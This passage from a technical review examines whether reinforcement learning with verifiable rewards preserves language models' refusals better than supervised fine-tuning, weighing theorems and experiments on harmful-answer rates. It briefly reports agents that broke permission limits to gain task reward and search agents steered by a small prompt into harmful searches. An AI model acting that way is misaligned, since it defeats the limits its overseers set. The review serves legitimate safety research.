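$$|\text{drift}| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

To calculate the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, divide each path's new probability by its old one, subtract 1, square the result and average over the starting probabilities. When $\beta$ is very small, the ratio is $1/p$ for successful paths and 0 for failing ones, which gives

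$$\chi^2 = p\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^2 + (1-p)(0-1)^2 = \frac{1}{p} - 1$$

For a problem that the model solves half the time, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because a safety rate can't change by more than 1. The bound is 2 at a success rate of 0.2. At 0.9 it is 0.33, which would still allow safety to fall from 90% to 57%. The formula for the drift gives a tighter limit of $1-p$, where $p$ is the success rate, because training can only move probability away from failing paths. This limit is 0.1 at a success rate of 0.9.

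These figures describe the best possible policy, which real training doesn't reach. With such a small $\beta$, that policy would solve nearly every training problem that the model had any real chance of solving at the start. Cho and colleagues stopped training early, so the drift on their training prompts may be much smaller than the limit. The theorem does not show how safety changes during training.

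GRPO also has a different optimum from the one in the proof. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation changes the weights. For a problem that the old and starting models both solve half the time, successful answers gain a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ over failing ones instead of $e^{1/\beta}$. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that the KL estimate GRPO uses in practice acts like a KL penalty in the reverse direction. An answer's weight is then $1/(1-x)$, where $x$ is its advantage over the average, divided by $\beta$. For a question with two possible answers, their result gives the better one a final probability of at least 0.998 when groups are large and $\beta = 0.04$, a common default.

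The zero-drift result holds under both formulas, because an answer's success is still the only thing about it that affects its weight. But the formulas weaken one of Cho and colleagues' explanations, that models trained with GRPO and with another algorithm, REINFORCE++, had similar safety results because the two algorithms have the same exponential optimum.

### Harmful prompts outside the training set

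A typical maths training set contains no harmful requests. Nearly every answer to a maths problem is safe, so the covariance is close to zero and the theorem correctly predicts almost no drift on those prompts. But a safety test checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help with a burglary.

Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward is zero outside the target tasks. If every path for the burglary request has $g = 0$, every weight is 1 and the model's behavior doesn't change. But the RLVR objective covers only the training prompts, so the theorem doesn't determine what the best policy does on other prompts. If the burglary request isn't in the training set, a policy that always refuses it gets the same score as one that always helps, as long as they answer the maths problems in the same way.

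The proof solves for the best policy on each prompt separately, as if a developer could change the answers to one prompt without affecting any others. Mroueh makes the same simplification and notes that this assumes a class of models large enough to represent every policy. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one kind of prompt can change its behavior on another.

As a very simple example, suppose one number, $\theta$, controls how readily a language model gives a full answer. The model attempts a maths problem with probability $\sigma(\theta + 1)$ and complies with a harmful request with probability $\sigma(\theta - 3)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Every maths attempt is correct and earns a reward of 1.

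| | Maths problems attempted | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training ($\theta = 0$) | 73% | 5% |
| After training ($\theta = 2$) | 95% | 27% |

All the answers to the maths problems are safe, so the covariance on the training prompts is zero, but the model has still become five times as likely to answer a harmful request. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. The divergence on the maths prompts is about 0.17, so with $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty is only 0.00017, while the gain in reward is 0.22.

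A model with billions of parameters doesn't have to link the two behaviors this closely, but some experiments have found a similar effect. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a method that continues training a model on test problems without known solutions, rewarding answers that match the model's own most common one. When the researchers mixed harmless general instructions into the data, all the models they tested gave more harmful answers to a separate set of jailbreak prompts. This shows that reinforcement learning on harmless prompts can change a model's behavior on harmful ones, although the method was not RLVR because no program checked the answers. InstructGPT's training gives another reason to be cautious about relying on the KL penalty, since raising it to 100 times the default did not prevent losses on reading tests.

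The assumption that each prompt is separate also makes it hard to explain why SFT is more dangerous than RLVR. If training a model to imitate maths solutions changed only its answers to maths problems, SFT would leave refusals unchanged too. But Qi and colleagues found that SFT on ordinary instructions seriously damaged a model's safety. Cho and colleagues prove nothing about SFT, so any advantage of RLVR on harmful prompts must come from something their theorem leaves out, such as how each method changes the shared weights.

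A developer could partly close the gap by adding harmful prompts to the training set and giving every answer to them a reward of zero. The KL penalty would then pull the model back towards its original behavior on those prompts, though only weakly when $\beta$ is 0.0001.

### How shared weights could carry the damage

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse how training on a harmless task can weaken safety. They assume that the starting model already behaves exactly as its developer wants. The loss of safety is then equal to the KL divergence between the old and new models on safety prompts, which may be very different from the training prompts. For small changes $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the loss is approximately

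$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix, $F$, measures how strongly changing the model's weights in each direction affects its answers to safety prompts. If only a few of the billions of possible directions matter much, a random change would almost certainly avoid them. This is a common reason for expecting unrelated training to be safe.

Springer and colleagues prove that starting out in a harmless direction isn't enough. Even if the first updates are almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the training loss can bend later updates towards them. When three conditions hold, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time early in training. Because the loss of safety depends on the square of that movement, it grows at least as fast as the fourth power. Doubling the training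 time would multiply this minimum loss by 16. The three conditions are:

- Safety depends mainly on a few directions in the weights.
- The initial updates almost completely avoid those directions.
- The curvature of the training loss pushes later updates into them.

The mathematics doesn't require the training loss to come from SFT, so in principle it could apply to RLVR. It is unknown whether RLVR meets the third condition, because the researchers trained models only on fixed example answers. Every dataset they used, including one of just 100 grade-school maths problems, made two small instruct models more harmful. They confirmed that safety depends on few directions. A simple measure of overlap between the weight changes and these directions mostly separated the more dangerous datasets from the less dangerous ones after full fine-tuning, but not after LoRA. The researchers did not test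 the fourth-power law directly, and calculating the curvature it depends on takes too much computation for models of this size.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can break safety even without training examples whose updates directly oppose the safety tuning, which are a common explanation for safety drift. In the paper's account, the model still represents which requests are unsafe, but changes in its later layers weaken the link between that representation and refusing. This is another reason to look beyond the initial direction of training.

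### Does each path have a fixed level of safety?

The proof also assumes that training never changes how safe a path is. The strength of this assumption depends on what counts as a path. If a path is the complete text of an answer, the assumption holds automatically, because the same text is just as safe after training as before. But there are then an enormous number of paths, and success must be independent of safety across all of them for the proof to hold.

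If a path is a broad strategy, such as explaining a task step by step, the assumption can fail. Suppose a model uses this strategy for half of all harmful requests, both before and after training, but the share of these answers that are safe drops from 90% to 70%. If nothing else changes, the model's safety rate falls by 10 percentage points, but the formula gives a drift of zero because the model still picks each path as often as it did before training.

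For evidence, Cho and colleagues cite *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025). Chen, Li and Zou compared how models solved number puzzles, long sums and difficult maths problems before and after RLVR. They sorted the models' reasoning into patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end. To measure how well a pattern worked, they gave the models from before and after RLVR the start of an answer that followed it and let them finish.

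After RLVR, the models used the more successful patterns more often. The success rate within each pattern "sometimes" stayed nearly unchanged, most clearly on the number puzzles. This supports the idea that RLVR mainly changes which approach a model picks, but it doesn't show that success rates within a pattern generally stay constant. Chen, Li and Zou measured only success on these tasks, so their results are not evidence that the safety of each pattern stays fixed.

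*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also supports this view, finding that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's token choices, mostly where the next token was uncertain. A method that targeted these points matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on reasoning tests and used much less compute. But a few changes can matter a great deal for safety, since the first few words of an answer can determine whether the model refuses.

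### Bounds on the tradeoff in supervised fine-tuning

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyze theoretically what happens when a developer uses SFT to improve a safety-tuned model's capability while trying to protect its safety. Their paper, *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, was published eight months before Cho and colleagues' paper. They measure safety and capability by how much probability the model gives to a set of ideal answers. The safety gap, $G_s$, is the model's average loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss possible. The capability gap, $G_f$, is the same quantity for the capability data, and smaller is better for both.

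One way to protect safety is to mix in safety examples. Developers often can't get the data behind a released model's safety tuning, so the theory allows them to use a substitute. Training then minimises

$$\text{loss on capability data} + \lambda \times \text{loss on substitute safety data}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on safety. The analysis assumes that the model can produce the ideal answers and that the log-probabilities of answers are bounded. Under these assumptions, the safety gap has an upper bound with two parts. One shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and the other depends on how much the substitute prompts and answers differ from the originals. Increasing $\lambda$ can't remove the second part, so more weight on poorly matched safety data may not restore the original behavior.

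The bound on the capability gap is

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\right)$$

Here $\hat{D}(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$ in the substitute safety data, $\hat{\mu}(x)$ is the distribution of answers to $x$ in that data, and $\mu_f(x)$ is the corresponding distribution in the capability data. The sum includes only prompts that can appear in both datasets, which the researchers call context overlap. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" might be paired with refusals in the safety data and with instructions in the capability data, so no model can fit both.

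Suppose such prompts make up 2% of the safety data, the divergence between the two sets of answers is 4, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The capability gap is then at most 0.5 × 0.02 × 4 = 0.04. If they make up 20% of the data, the limit rises to 0.4. If there are none, the limit is zero for every $\lambda$, so the developer can emphasise safety more without losing any capability.

This last result fits poorly with the word "fundamental" in the title. An upper bound limits how large the loss can be, but proving that a tradeoff is unavoidable would require a lower bound. The theorem proves that there is no capability loss when the datasets don't overlap and the model is flexible enough.

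That proviso is the same simplification Cho and colleagues make. The proof compares the trained model with one that gives the ideal capability answer to every capability prompt and the ideal safety answer to every other prompt, and it assumes that a single set of weights can do both. It also counts only identical prompts as overlap, so "How do I kill a Python process?" in the safety data and "How do I stop a Python process?" in the capability data would count as unrelated. But Xue and colleagues' experiments on refusal triggers suggest that refusals also spread between similar prompts.

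The other way to protect safety is to keep the weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original model's, without using any safety data. If the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ for each unit of distance, then

$$G_s(\text{after}) \le G_s(\text{before}) + L_s\,\varepsilon$$

With $L_s = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the safety gap can grow by at most 0.2. The corresponding theorem on capability guarantees an improvement that depends on how steep and how curved the capability loss is at the starting weights. The theorem's statement omits $\varepsilon$, but its proof uses a step from those weights that must be no longer than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than this step, the same argument guarantees a smaller improvement, so a stronger safety guarantee means a weaker capability guarantee.

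Chen, Shen and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama-2-7B, but without harmful prompts. They first trained the model on Orca, a general set of instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated that as its safety tuning. They then measured how much its loss on Orca rose after further training. Their main findings were:

- Substitute data with answers from GPT-4 protected the original behavior better than data with the same prompts and answers from an older model.
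- Training on code edits, which have little in common with Orca's prompts, gave the smallest capability gap.
- Limiting changes to the weights could protect the original behavior, but it left a larger capability gap than mixing in data.

The results match the theory's predictions about training data in general, but they don't show how often the models would answer a harmful request.

A later test of SafeLoRA, which the researchers cite as an example of limiting weight changes, did measure harmful answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that SafeLoRA made Llama models safer than ordinary LoRA did but consistently lowered their accuracy. Results for Qwen models differed, and in one case SafeLoRA made both safety and accuracy worse. Limiting weight changes therefore doesn't produce the same tradeoff in every model.

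### Do the two theories conflict?

The two papers' theorems are compatible, although one title refers to fundamental tradeoffs and the other to breaking them. Chen, Shen and colleagues analyse SFT with extra protection for safety, and their bounds allow capability to improve without reducing safety in some cases. Cho and colleagues analyse RLVR and find that safety can fall when success and safety are related. Neither paper proves that SFT must reduce safety or that RLVR must preserve it.

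Conflict is also likely under similar conditions in the two theories. In the SFT theory, capability suffers when the same prompt has different ideal answers in the two datasets. In the RLVR theory, safety suffers when the answers that earn a reward tend to be unsafe. Both proofs cover only conflicts over how to answer a given prompt, and leave out the possibility that training on one prompt will change the answers to another.

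The bound on weight changes is an exception, because it covers safety on prompts outside the training set and applies to any model within the distance $\varepsilon$, whatever the training method. If RLVR changes the weights less than SFT does, or changes them in directions that matter less for safety, it could cause less drift even on harmful prompts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning favours solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model on the new task, which is a related reason to expect less drift. But a small divergence on maths problems doesn't guarantee a small change in the weights. The bound is also useful only if $L_s$ is known, and Chen, Shen and colleagues did not estimate it for any model.

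## Experiments comparing verifiable-reward training with supervised fine-tuning

Theory doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) preserves a model's refusals, so that needs experiments. Cho and colleagues tested eight trained models on harmful prompts and compared each with the model it started from. On average, RLVR lowered the harmful-answer rate by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.75 points. They conclude that safety depends on whether the reward is verifiable.

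The averages support a weaker conclusion. The harmful-answer rate rose in all three RLVR models that started from instruct models, and the SFT models had learned far more mathematics. In better-matched experiments, reinforcement learning also does less damage than SFT, but the results suggest that on-policy data is the reason. In experiments from late 2026, much of the difference disappears when SFT uses a lower learning rate.

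### The results by starting model

All eight models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Cho and colleagues trained three of the six RLVR models and downloaded the rest. Both SFT models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, came from other groups. Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts:

- 1,000 from BeaverTails
- 178 instructions to produce hate speech
- 100 requests that put someone's physical safety at risk
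- 100 harmful questions from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness
- 40 on divisive subjects such as immigration

The rates below come from the HarmBench classifier. The last column combines the five sets, counting every prompt once.

| Starting model | Training | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | Change over all prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 |
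| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | +34.3 |

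The six RLVR rows average −3.3 points and the two SFT rows average +24.75, almost exactly matching the published averages. The RLVR average is negative only because of large drops in the two models built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other four rose by an average of 2.4 points.

Their fall is weak evidence of whether RLVR preserves refusals, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B rarely refused to begin with. It isn't clear that the two models became much safer, either. On BeaverTails, the average harm score (out of 4) fell only from 2.90 to 2.86 with GRPO and to 2.76 with REINFORCE++. The HarmBench classifier is instructed not to count vague or very short answers, so the models may have written less complete harmful answers rather than refusing.

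The 32-billion-parameter instruct model is a better test because it had more refusals to lose. On BeaverTails, its harmful answers rose from 99 to 157 out of 1,000. The standard error depends on how many individual prompts changed, which Cho and colleagues don't report, but it is largest if no prompt drew a harmful answer both before and after training. In that case 256 prompts changed, and the standard error is

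$$\frac{\sqrt{256 - 58^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% confidence interval for the rise is then 2.7 to 8.9 points. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a result this large even once in the 30 comparisons of an RLVR model with its starting model on a single prompt set. The harm score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. The 7-billion-parameter model's rise from 14.3% to 17.1% could be due to chance.

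On the other four sets, the 32-billion-parameter model hardly changed:

| Prompts | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Divisive subjects (40) | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Physical safety (100) | 16% | 14% |
| Harmful questions (100) | 10% | 12% |

Together these total about 40 harmful answers before training and 39 after. With only 418 prompts, the comparison could have missed a rise of up to about 4 percentage points. The safest reading is that RLVR weakened this model's refusals on some kinds of harmful prompts but not noticeably on others.

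SFT did much more damage to the same starting model. On BeaverTails, the rise was seven times as large for s1.1-32B as with RLVR, and three times as large for OpenThinker-32B. The data are consistent with RLVR being safer than these two examples of SFT, but not with it leaving safety unchanged.

### Why the two SFT models are a poor comparison

The RLVR model learned very little from its training:

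| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.6 | 13.3 | 9.9% |
| After RLVR | 82.2 | 16.7 | 15.7% |
| After SFT (OpenThinker) | 93.2 | 60.0 | 27.5% |
| After SFT (s1.1) | 91.6 | 53.3 | 50.3% |

RLVR added three correct answers on MATH500 and one on AIME. A likely reason for these small gains is that the training problems were too easy. Cho and colleagues report training on GSM8K, grade-school maths problems, although a table in their appendix names the harder MATH set. The starting model already solved 95.5% of GSM8K's test problems, which suggests that it had little to learn from GRPO training on that set. A model that changes little in training will usually keep its refusals, whatever the training method.

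The 7-billion-parameter instruct model didn't clearly improve either. Its MATH500 score fell from 77.2 to 76.2, but it solved two more AIME problems. The large gains came in models without instruction tuning. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score rose from 64.6 to 78.2, while its rate of harmful answers to the physical-safety prompts rose from 45% to 55%.

The training text differed too. OpenThinker and s1.1 learned by imitating long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, so SFT changed the style and length of the models' answers as well as their maths. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested such imitation by training a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google on answers from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model lost a much broader range of its earlier abilities than the Qwen model. On GPQA Diamond, the Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. The paper attributes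 the difference to how well the student matches the teacher, though the Gemma model was also an instruct model and the Qwen model was not.

A fair test would give both methods the same starting model and the same problems, and would compare them after similar gains.

### A better-matched test

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) came closer to this. It trained four instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

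They compared three main methods on the same prompts for two passes through the data:

- SFT used answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.
- Self-SFT used answers that the starting model had written before training.
- GRPO used answers that the model wrote during training.

For both versions of SFT, the researchers kept only answers that GRPO's checker marked correct. They then measured how much each model's average score changed on five tasks it had not trained on: the other two target tasks, the MATH problems, and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

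The table gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on the other five. REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | +17.8 / −7.7 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +7.5 / +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
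| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, REINFORCE | +5.7 / −2.9 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +11.9 / +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO improved the Llama model by more than twice as much as SFT did and caused no measurable loss elsewhere, so the advantage of reinforcement learning there can't come only from learning less. SFT produced larger gains than GRPO on IFEval with both models, and a gain 1 point larger on MMLU with the Qwen model.

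Chen, Razin and colleagues published only the average over the five tasks, which makes the safety result harder to determine. After GRPO on MMLU, the Llama model's average rose by 0.2 points. The average would have risen by the same amount if both safety scores had fallen by 5 points and the other three had risen by about 3.7 each.

A rough calculation shows that SFT must also have lowered the safety scores. An average fall of 38.5 points over five tasks is a total of 192.5 points. The Llama model's gains in the table imply that it started at no more than 74.8 on IFEval and 39.6 on Countdown, and Meta reported a score of about 52 on MATH for this model. Even if SFT had reduced all three scores to zero, about 26 points of the total fall would be left, so the two safety scores must have fallen by at least 13 points on average.

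SFT also damaged ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training. After SFT on Countdown it won none, compared with 42.0% after GRPO. The SFT model lost its ability to hold a conversation as well as its refusals, which suggests that this SFT run was unusually destructive.

### What the ablations found

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, so Chen, Razin and colleagues changed them one at a time. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare each answer with the others in its group, reduced the gains on the trained tasks but still caused little forgetting. This left on-policy data as the most likely explanation for the low forgetting.

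The researchers tested that explanation by making SFT more on-policy. In Iterative-SFT, the model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trains on the correct ones. With two Qwen models, this matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU and caused little or no forgetting. SFT on answers collected during a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

Fine-tuning a model on answers it wrote before training (Self-SFT) can still make it worse at other tasks. Self-SFT on MMLU lowered the smallest Llama model's average on other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points for SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 points for GRPO. If on-policy data explains GRPO's smaller loss, the data have to be updated as the model changes.

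### One mode and two modes

The result conflicts with a common intuition about KL divergence. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal model and $\pi$ is the one in training, SFT minimises the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for missing any answer the ideal model gives, so one might expect SFT to preserve old abilities. Reverse KL lets a model concentrate on a few good answers and drop the rest.

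Chen, Razin and colleagues explored this with a simulation in which every possible answer is a point on a line. A bell curve centred at −3 represents the old abilities, and another centred at 3.5 represents the new task. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the model's own curve overlapped with each. They stopped training when the gain on the new task reached 0.9 or after 1,000 steps.

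In the one-mode version, the model is a single bell curve that starts near the old abilities and can reach the new task only by moving or stretching. Training with forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve, while training with reverse KL lost 0.70, so forward KL preserved slightly more of it, as expected.

In the two-mode version, the model started with three quarters of its probability in a curve near the old abilities and the rest in a curve at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the smaller curve to the new task and left the larger one mostly intact. Forward KL stretched the smaller curve and then drew probability away from the larger one, losing 0.12 of the overlap. A lower learning rate reduced this loss, but the model then failed to learn the new task.

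The researchers argue that real language models are more like the two-mode version because they can already do many things. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when they placed the new task farther from the smaller curve. The simulation also puts both abilities on the same line, as if they were different answers to one prompt, so it doesn't show how training on maths problems would affect answers to separate, harmful requests.

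### RL's Razor and the distance a model moves

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a related explanation in *RL's Razor*. They argue that, of the many models that can solve a task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. SFT moves the model towards the example answers, which may be far from what the starting model would produce.

They demonstrated this with a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. It answers with a digit, and any even digit is correct for an even number. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives probability 0.60 to "4", 0.19 to "8", 0.01 to "0" and 0.20 to odd digits. The closest fully correct solution removes the odd digits and scales up the others, which has a KL divergence from the starting network of

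$$\log\frac{1}{0.80} \approx 0.22$$

If the SFT examples label every even number "0", the solution is just as accurate, but the divergence is log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent, even without a KL penalty.

To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the network on pictures of clothing, which it had learned to classify before the new training. KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor, with an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure. When the researchers chose the SFT labels to minimize the divergence, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

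They also trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method and leaving out the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning again gave the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting, and KL divergence predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Another comparison separated the effect of on-policy data from the effect of learning from wrong answers. On-policy training worked about as well with correct answers alone, and adding wrong answers to offline training didn't help. The tests of forgetting covered general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding, but not harmful requests.

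Chen, Razin and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 ($R^2$ of about 0.27). They pooled 18 training runs on three tasks, and divergences on Countdown were often more than ten times those on the other tasks. Taking the logarithm of each divergence reduces the influence of these large values but raises the correlation only to 0.62. GRPO still had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on every task. KL divergence was less useful for comparing the two versions of SFT. On MMLU, Self-SFT produced a smaller divergence than ordinary SFT in both small models but caused more forgetting.

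Later work also casts doubt on distance as a full explanation. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), an SFT model and an on-policy model moved almost exactly the same distance by another measure, but the SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the on-policy model kept 95%. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning retained more than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. However, they measured the divergence on old tasks, not the new one, and started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so their result doesn't directly test the relationship in *RL's Razor*.

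### How much of the difference is the learning rate?

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. Chen, Razin and colleagues reported that a lower rate made Self-SFT forget less but also kept it from reaching the same accuracy, even with more passes through the data. If that were generally true, lowering the learning rate could not reduce forgetting in SFT without also limiting what the model learns.

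Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenge this. They reran the worst case in the earlier study, SFT of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, and reproduced the severe forgetting. They then lowered both the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples behind each update). A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, and smaller batches help make up for this by allowing more updates per pass through the data. This SFT run matched GRPO's accuracy on MMLU and caused essentially no forgetting.

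On a tool-use task with a Qwen2.5 model, the gentler settings scored about 1 point lower on the new task and more than 9 points higher on the old ones, averaged over three runs. Joshi and colleagues measured retention in nine categories, including WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, so heavy damage to safety would probably have shown up in the average. The average could hide smaller changes, as it could in the earlier study.

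*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) isolated the effect of on-policy data more cleanly. The study trained small models to match the word-by-word predictions of larger ones, and varied only the source of the training answers, the direction of the KL divergence or the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. On-policy answers did not consistently reduce forgetting, and off-policy answers usually caused slightly less of it at the same learning rate.

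This is strong evidence that on-policy data isn't always necessary, although matching a teacher's predictions gives a model much more information than a right-or-wrong reward. The learning rate may not explain everything either, since Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings for SFT and still found that reinforcement learning did better. On-policy training could also be easier to tune. Joshi and colleagues found that an on-policy form of fine-tuning tolerated a wider range of settings than SFT, but it too could cause heavy forgetting when they chose settings only for performance on the new task.

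The safety results of Qi and colleagues only partly fit this account. Higher learning rates generally made their models less safe, but so did smaller batches. Joshi and colleagues lowered the learning rate and batch size together, so their result doesn't show that smaller batches are safer on their own.

### Experiments that measure safety directly

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They measured capability with OSWorld, a set of ordinary desktop tasks, and safety with OS-BLIND, in which innocent-looking instructions can lead to harm. The safety score is the share of attacks that fail.

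| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| SFT on ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| SFT on ordinary tasks and safety examples | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| The same, followed by GRPO on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

GRPO rewarded only task completion, yet the agent kept nearly all the safety it had gained from SFT. The published percentages fit a test of 300 tasks, so the 2-point fall in safety would be six tasks and could be chance. This is encouraging evidence for RLVR because capability clearly improved. But Kang and colleagues didn't compare it with SFT by continuing to train the same safe agent on ordinary tasks with SFT. Their learning rate for GRPO was also a fifteenth of the rate for SFT. The safety score is also limited because an agent can avoid an attack by failing at the task.

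*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) had a less reassuring result after training Qwen and Llama instruct models to use a search engine. When users made harmful requests directly, the trained models mostly kept refusing and turned to harmless searches. But a small prompt that triggered a search led them into a series of harmful ones, and their safety fell below that of the original instruct models. A test with only direct requests would have missed most of this decline. GRPO reduced safety more than PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

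*Shortcuts and Boundaries* reports a much larger loss in agents that had to work within limits. The model finished the task within restricted permissions in 72.9% of attempts before training, and in 25.0% after training with a reward only for the task. The reward was verifiable and the data were on-policy, but the model could get more reward by breaking the rules.

On-policy training can also protect a model, because it reinforces only answers the model itself writes. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes earlier safety training as limiting what the model explores under GRPO. If the model almost never writes a harmful answer to a prompt, GRPO has few such answers to reinforce. This protection weakens when the model already breaks a rule in some of its attempts, as the untrained agent in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* seems to have done.

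On-policy data may also reduce the safety tax. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) had reasoning models write their own answers during safety tuning. A frozen copy of the model, with extra safety instructions in its prompt, then guided each word. With the same data, this balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed answers, by 8.85 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.49 points for one with 0.6 billion. The gain was smaller for larger models.

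### Verifiability, the KL penalty or on-policy data?

Verifiability is the least supported explanation for the difference in forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues used the same checker to select the SFT answers and to reward GRPO, so every SFT example was verifiably correct, and SFT still caused severe forgetting. None of these experiments compares a verifiable reward with a learned one with everything else held equal. A checker may help indirectly by making on-policy training practical, since it can easily grade new answers, but grading the task correctly doesn't protect behavior that the checker doesn't test.

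The KL penalty doesn't explain much either. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting without it in *RL's Razor* and in most of the runs in *Retaining by Doing*. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Forgetting has an upper limit that depends on KL divergence on the old task's prompts. A penalty on new prompts can therefore prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old, and maths problems are usually far from harmful requests.

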